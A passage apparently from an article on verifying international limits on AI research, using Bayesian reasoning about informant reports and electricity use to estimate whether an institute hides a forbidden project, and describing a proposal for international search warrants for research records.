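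Suppose an agency thinks there is a 2 percent chance that an institute is hiding forbidden research, or odds of 1 to 49. An informant then reports a secret project there, and the agency judges that such a report is five times as likely if the project exists. The odds rise to 5 to 49, or about 9 percent, enough to justify a closer look but not an accusation. The agency then finds that the institute uses more electricity than its declared chips would need. If this is ten times as likely with a secret project as without one, the odds become 50 to 49, or about even.

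A second informant as reliable as the first would raise the probability to 84 percent, but only if the two had learned of the project separately. If one had heard the story from the other, the probability should stay at about 50 percent. The Soviet Union benefited from this kind of check in the 1940s, when Fuchs and Hall both supplied the plutonium bomb design. Soviet officials could then be more confident that the design was not American disinformation.

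The agency should therefore find out how each informant got their information, and ask for details that it can check, such as a chip purchase or the names of the team. It must do this without revealing who the informant is. For example, it could interview fifty researchers so that the one it wants to hear from doesn't stand out.

A verification body would also need evidence from its own inspectors, because a government that passes on a tip may have its own motives. AI research leaves nothing like the uranium particles found at Turquzabad, but Scher points out that researchers usually need to record their ideas and experiments. He proposes international search warrants for these records. They would be modeled partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention's short-notice inspections, which members can request at any site in a member state but never have.
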